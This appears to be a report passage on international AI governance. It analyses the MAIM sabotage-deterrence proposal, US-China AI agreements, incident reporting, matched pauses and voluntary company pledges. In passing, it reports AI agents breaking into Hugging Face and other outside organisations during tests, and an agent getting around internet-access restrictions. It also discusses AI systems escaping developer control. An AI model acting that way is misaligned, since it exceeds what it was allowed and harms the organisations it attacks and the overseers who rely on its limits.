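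Inspections could resolve most of these cases. The draft allows up to 20 in each country every year, nearly enough for all 24 flagged buildings. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before using force. But the council has no deadline for its ruling, and it can block inspections in the countries where a mistaken strike would be most dangerous. When the council reviews a strike afterwards, it could condemn a mistake but not undo it, and an attacker with a seat on the council could block the condemnation.

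A strike could also start a war. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, so the treaty should spell out when force is acceptable and how it must end. They think clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make force harder to misuse.

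The wars over Iran's nuclear programme support part of this reply, since Israel and the United States attacked without a treaty authorising them to. Written limits on targets and aims might restrain some governments. But a promise not to retaliate would itself have to be enforced, and a country under attack would have good reason to doubt that the attacker was observing those limits. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, China's leaders would have minutes or hours to decide whether more were coming, with little evidence beyond the US government's public statement that the strike was limited.

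## Would threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government that feared a rival's AI project could sabotage it without waiting for a treaty to authorise an attack. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) proposed using the threat of such sabotage to prevent a race. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

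### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and cause a catastrophe. They expect a threatened government to disrupt the project before it produces a superintelligence.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* breaks the argument into steps, assuming the United States is leading the race. In this argument, China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China, so the two countries settle on limits for both.

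Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They consider this the most likely route to dominance. It could also lead to a loss of control, because people would supervise very little of the work.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a rival could respond to an AI project with increasing force. Besides spying on the project, the rival could disrupt it covertly, then openly through cyberattacks, then by physically attacking data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities that threatened more than AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down.

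Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep sabotage from starting a war. In a summary of their paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they recommend that states explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what the data centres are used for. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, and transparency would help rivals avoid attacking a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

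The proposal is both a prediction and a policy. The paper's summary describes the world as "already approaching" such a stand-off, but also recommends steps to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the two are hard to separate. In a comment on their article, a defender of the paper conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In the defender's version, AI projects happen to be easy to watch and disrupt today, and states should agree to keep them that way.

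The policy is easier to justify if states would sabotage one another's projects anyway, as predicted, because agreed rules could then make the sabotage less dangerous. If they would not, promoting the idea might create a new danger.

### Does it meet the conditions for deterrence?

Abecassis tests the proposal against a checklist based partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND. Deterrence needs a clear red line that a state cannot get around, and rivals must be able to see the state cross it. The threat must be credible and outweigh what the state would gain. Deterrence also needs assurance, which is not on his list, because a state has no reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to attack anyway.

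Abecassis thinks the lack of a workable red line is the main problem. AI systems will probably take over AI research gradually. If they do 30 percent of the work one year, 60 percent the next and 90 percent the year after, China never has an obvious moment to attack. Waiting until AI systems do all of it would be risky, because superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. States also can't easily avoid developing the dangerous skills in their models, since a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too.

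He would prefer a much earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals could judge how far a project had advanced. They can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend just as much on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a capable model built comparatively cheaply. A government could also mistake a harmless project for a threat. For example, the United States might attack a Chinese stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud-computing service.

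Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. But no instrument can measure how close an AI project is to superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, which would give rivals a better view of each other's AI projects. Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it can't see whether the rival has crossed it, so it can't use that threat to obtain inspections.

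The threat also depends on sabotage working. Abecassis expects sabotage to only delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. War games are weak evidence, however, and even a delay might give governments time to negotiate.

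Physical attacks could do more damage, but two nuclear powers would have to be willing to risk them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recounts an argument he made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

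The RAND critics objected that a racing state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. This is a version of Iklé's problem with responses that only restore the balance. Suppose a project costs 100 and superintelligence is worth 1,000. Even if sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time, the remaining 20 percent chance of getting superintelligence is worth 200, twice what the project costs. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter the state. Abecassis acknowledges that cautious leaders might still refuse to spend so much on a one in five chance, but he doubts that delay alone would deter a government that believed its survival was at stake.

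Assurance is difficult for similar reasons. China would need to believe that the United States would leave its ordinary AI industry alone if it avoided a recursion. But the United States would benefit commercially from damaging that industry, and it could claim to have seen something alarming as a reason for sabotage. Spying would not build much trust either, because an agent who learns how far a project has progressed may also steal its methods.

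### Why striking early may pay

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks them or may lack them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage of AI |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Progress towards superintelligence is gradual |
| States can see missiles coming | States may be able to hide AI projects |
| The victim knows who attacked | A victim may be unable to trace an AI-enabled attack |
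| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Sabotage might fail or only cause a delay |
| Weapons are unlikely to launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the danger | Governments do not yet share this view of AI |

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to strike first, so it can wait when a warning is unclear. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival succeeds. If it waits too long, the rival's superintelligence may be able to block any sabotage. Mazarr says this "inverts" the logic of mutual assured destruction, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

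Fear of a rival's attack can make attacking first more attractive. Suppose a state would lose 300 units from retaliation if it attacked a rival's project, and 1,000 if it let the rival build superintelligence. The state attacks if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. Now suppose it also sees a 20 percent chance that the rival will attack first, which would mean a loss of 500. This adds 100 to the expected loss from waiting, so the state now attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If it thinks the chance of a rival attack is more than 60 percent, it attacks even if it is sure that the rival is not about to succeed.

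The rival can reason the same way, so each side's fear increases the other's. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. Let *V* be the prize for a successful nuclear first strike, *π* its chance of success, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking pays only if

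*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *π* is 10 percent, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must exceed 9,100. Doubling the damage, *D*, to 2,000 raises the threshold to 18,100, so a more destructive war is easier to deter.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the size of the disaster does not affect a state's choice between racing and waiting. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival may cause one anyway, so the damage counts equally against both options. But the model is about deploying AI and leaves out sabotage. If a state could reliably stop its rival, holding back would reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster would matter again. The model helps to explain why someone would want a threat like MAIM, but it can't show whether the threat would work.

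### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argued that because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, it needs neither a force that can survive a first strike nor certainty about who carried out an attack. They compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

That comparison is not very encouraging. Unlike China, Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear weapons, and the strikes on its nuclear sites left inspectors unable to find much of its enriched uranium. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. They want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning, but the warning will fail if the targeted government mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault or blames the wrong country.

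MAIM's defenders answer the charge of instability by arguing that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM. Governments that could not see what their rivals were doing would be tempted to attack early, whatever doctrine they followed. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Declared escalation ladders and inspections would make such attacks less likely. This is a good reply to critics who compare MAIM with a world free of such dangers, but it assumes that governments already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival.

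Mazarr sees no sign yet that Washington or Beijing thinks this way. He says that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the chance that the first premise of the MAIM argument holds at about 70 percent, partly because China's leaders may find talk of decisive AI advantages too speculative. If each of the three steps in Wildeford and Delaney's version had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 34 percent chance of being true.

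Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to recognise that threats of sabotage can deter rivals. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and would need little reason to extend this work to AI. Public opinion could also shift, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage as coercive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. Governments may accept this argument, but it conflicts with the UN Charter's limits on self-defence.

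They reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that did enough damage to critical infrastructure. The generals have never said how much damage would be enough, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival might not notice a recursion. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because if fear of nuclear retaliation protects the American grid from China, it may protect American data centres too.

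Abecassis worried that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave time to respond. If those projections are wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line, much as Abecassis recommends. They therefore disagree with Abecassis less about the best red line than about whether threats could bring about the inspections needed to enforce it.

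Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend money on defences, which would slow its research, and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. If it kept going despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. They add that data centres would be hard to protect because the hardware is too large and gives off too much heat to move underground easily.

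They also mention that a powerful state could interrupt the fragile supply of AI chips for months or years. This pressure would be dangerous because most of the best chips come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues already expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to VnEconomy's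 *Trung tâm dữ liệu trở thành mục tiêu quân sự mới*.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

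The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. Guards and fences can't stop a drone, and the damage lasted for months. But AP described the initial disruption as localised and limited. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and designs its services to survive the loss of a single data centre. An AI developer with a saved copy of its model and enough spare chips could also continue elsewhere, though one that depended on a single huge site might lose months.

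Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf provide little evidence about whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and it was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether destroying a data centre was worth starting a war. An attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would also carry a much greater risk of nuclear escalation than one in the Gulf.

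### Could such threats support a treaty?

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to an agreement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect and stop violations. States would rely at first on their own spies and cyber forces, which agreed inspections could later supplement. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to negotiate and a way to enforce any agreement.

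A treaty could in turn make the threat more effective. The state in the earlier example would spend 100 on a project worth 1,000. Suppose that without a treaty, its rivals have a 50 percent chance of discovering the project in time, and 80 percent of their attacks would succeed. The project then survives 60 percent of the time, so the state expects to gain 500 after subtracting the 100 it spends. Now suppose a treaty's inspections raise the chance of discovery to 90 percent, and a state caught cheating also loses a treaty it valued at 300. The project survives only 28 percent of the time and the state expects to lose 90 by cheating, so it complies. If the treaty had the same inspections but nobody could stop the project, the state would still expect to gain 630 by cheating.

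But threats of sabotage could make it harder to get inspectors into data centres. China might keep them out of those that its rivals had threatened to attack, much as Iran has kept them away from its nuclear sites. Moving data centres away from cities would protect civilians but also make the data centres easier to attack.

Some RAND researchers would prefer to make such attacks less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would also strengthen, disperse and hide data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. They do not aim to restrict the pace of AI progress.

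Hiding and scattering data centres to make them more resilient would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also make a limit on AI much harder to verify. The early red line that Abecassis recommends depends on states keeping their chips where others can count them. Promises not to attack would fit a treaty better if they covered only declared sites that were open to inspectors. A country would then be safer declaring its chips than hiding them.

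A treaty could reserve sabotage for undeclared sites and for countries that refuse inspections. States would then know how to avoid an attack, which would give them more assurance than MAIM alone. The threat would be most believable against a country without nuclear weapons, especially if the United States and China made it together. They would deter each other only if each believed the other would risk nuclear war to stop a project whose progress it could only estimate.

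## Which AI limits could states and companies keep without a strong enforcer?

Nuclear powers can hardly bomb each other's data centres to enforce a limit on AI. Some agreements would not need such a threat, though, because a party would gain little by breaking them. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack, and satellites would have spotted an unannounced launch anyway. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

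Such an agreement is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. For AI, candidates include notices of accidents, warnings of large training runs, human control of certain military decisions, and short pauses that each side matches.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet had one sentence on the channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the fact sheet gave no start date and left open which incidents would count and what each side would share. The Chinese government also announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

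The November meeting in Shenzhen produced several promises but little in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication about AI risks and repeated his call for human control of AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, told reporters he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

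| Subject | Where it was announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | Written statements by both governments | Any limit on AI |
| **Incident channel** | Written statements by both governments | A start date and a definition of an incident |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | A speech by Bessent before the Shenzhen meeting | Published terms |
| **Human control of major military operations** | A television interview with Bessent | A definition of human control and a way to check it |
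| **"Joint guardrails"** | Trump's remarks to reporters | Content and a timetable |

The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reporting accidents

A quick warning about an AI accident could help the government that sends it as well as the one that receives it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American system did this in China, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate, which a warning could prevent. But governments also have reasons to hide accidents, because doing so avoids embarrassment and keeps rivals from learning what their systems can do.

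The other side would often discover an accident that crossed its border. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which has no penalties.

AI accidents are harder to trace than radioactive fallout. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government can report only what its companies notice and tell it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first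 have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

The channel would be least reliable for accidents inside a laboratory. If a Chinese system escaped its developers' control without touching a foreign network, American officials might never find out, and reporting the escape would reveal how advanced the system was. A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. But governments can already stay silent or lie, so even a channel that worked only some of the time would be an improvement.

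### Announcing large training runs

Governments could also warn each other before large training runs, much as they do before missile tests. The United States and China have announced no such agreement, but the European Union has a domestic rule that requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The United States introduced its own reporting requirement in 2023, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. His government might therefore have to restore a similar rule before it could promise China reliable warnings.

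A country that kept a training run secret might gain a few months' surprise over its rival. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they can't distinguish a training run from other work in a data centre. The rival would probably learn about an unannounced commercial run when the company released the model, and it might never learn about a military one. Advance warnings of training runs would therefore be most reliable for models that companies already planned to publicise.

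Even honest warnings could do harm. A notice that China was about to train its largest AI system might lead American companies to shorten their own safety tests, much like the competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

### Human control of military decisions

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account of the meeting did not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

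The nuclear rule is easy to keep because a leader whose weapons would survive a first strike can take time to decide, and a mistaken launch would be disastrous for both sides. The United States had also adopted the rule as policy two years before the agreement with Xi.

In conventional war, a military could gain an advantage by breaking a rule that a person must approve each shot. A commander who waits for approval may lose to one who doesn't, especially in a battle between swarms of drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that China's military has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

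If the United States or China broke their understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI, the other would have almost no way of knowing. The same weapon can wait for an officer's approval or fire without it, depending on its software. Even an officer who approves 200 targets an hour has only 18 seconds for each, which may be too little time to judge them. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the understanding, Volný asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding will probably hold only where each country's generals are unwilling to leave the decision to a machine.

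### Matched pauses

In a matched pause, each side stops some kind of AI development for a fixed time, provided the other does too. A country that cheated would gain roughly the progress it made while its rival stood still. If China cheated during a two-week pause, it would close about a fifteenth of the seven-month American lead that Finke cites.

The United States could tolerate losing two weeks of its lead over China if China cheated during one two-week pause. But if the United States took three months to discover the cheating, China could cheat during six pauses in a row and close 40 percent of the gap. Short pauses therefore limit the damage only if each side can verify that the other kept one pause before the next begins.

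No governments have tried to keep limits on AI without a strong enforcer. Rival AI companies face a similar problem, and in 2026 they gave some evidence of how restraint works when competitors are free to continue.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The revised promise would therefore require nothing in a close race, which resembles the assurance problem between states. The change also illustrates a weakness of promises a company makes only to itself, since the company can rewrite them without anyone else's consent.

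Both companies nevertheless paused some work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering its most capable models, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access.

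These pauses did not depend on a rival pausing too. A model that breaks into strangers' computers can bring its developer lawsuits and new regulation, so each company had its own reasons to stop. But the companies paused only after something had gone wrong, and mostly for weeks, so the pauses are weak evidence that they would stop for years over a danger that had not yet appeared.

Amodei proposed a more deliberate slowdown in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion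 to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

The two companies quickly matched each other on the easiest step, which was letting in outside evaluators. Evaluators may learn some secrets, but they do not stop a company from competing, and they can complain publicly if it shuts them out. They could later help check whether companies are keeping to a mutual pause. Slowing down would hurt the companies much more, and neither promised to do it alone. If only these two slowed down, their competitors could take their customers. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

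### Three voluntary pledges

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Critics call it unenforceable because it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could report that a company had broken its word, but no court could punish the company. The accord does at least include most of the leading American competitors, so none can say that it alone bears the burden.

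The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has the opposite weakness, because its signatories ask for a lot but have little control over the companies that would have to comply. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched it on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to test their models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

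Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States and China did not sign. One signatory, the Netherlands, could put real pressure on AI developers because ASML makes its chipmaking machines there, but the Call does not mention chips.

France, which was not among the first signatories of the Call, launched its own Paris Call on 9 November. Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked enforcement power. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

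### Do small steps lead to deeper limits?

Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and should build verification systems that can keep up with the technology (ChannelNews, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*, 2026). The Montreal Protocol grew from a modest start, and AI limits could too, because an incident channel requires technical staff and company reporting rules that a deeper limit would also need.

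Trump's position has moved a little. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Two months later, he was promising joint guardrails. The talks may have helped, though WGCU notes that he was also under pressure at home over growing technology outages.

In a staged agreement, each side would take the next, more demanding step only if the other had kept the previous one. How much a side learns about the other's trustworthiness at each stage depends on how tempting it was to cheat. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is trustworthy. A trustworthy China would have a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement to give notice of accidents. A China that planned to cheat later would have a 90 percent chance, because keeping the agreement requires little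 sacrifice. If China keeps it, American confidence should rise only to 51 percent.

A pause is a better test because a state gives up more by keeping it. Suppose an untrustworthy China had only a 40 percent chance of keeping a two-week pause. One kept pause should then raise American confidence from 50 to 70 percent, and a second to 85 percent. That is just above the 80 percent at which state A held back in the earlier example of an assurance problem. The test works only if the United States can tell whether China paused. A patient cheat might also keep both pauses and cheat later, when it had more to gain.

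Critics fear that small steps will replace larger ones. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants governments to use existing laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Such penalties would give companies a much stronger reason to comply than the White House accord does, but they would not restrain a government's own secret project.

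The US and Chinese governments also may not want to go further. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA. CBS News reported that Trump said after that summit, "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks the Chinese leadership's goal in this year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

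Nuclear history supports both views. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow came nine years before SALT I and 24 years before the INF Treaty's inspections. But the partial test ban, also signed in 1963, seems to have relieved some of the pressure for a complete one. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which had spread fallout and alarmed the public. Both countries then carried out more tests underground than they had in the atmosphere. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

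An AI agreement may not have that much time. If the computation needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds a year, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take less than one after nine years. The decline may well slow, but even if it slowed a lot, a staged agreement would need early dates for moving from notices to limits, and Washington and Beijing have set none.
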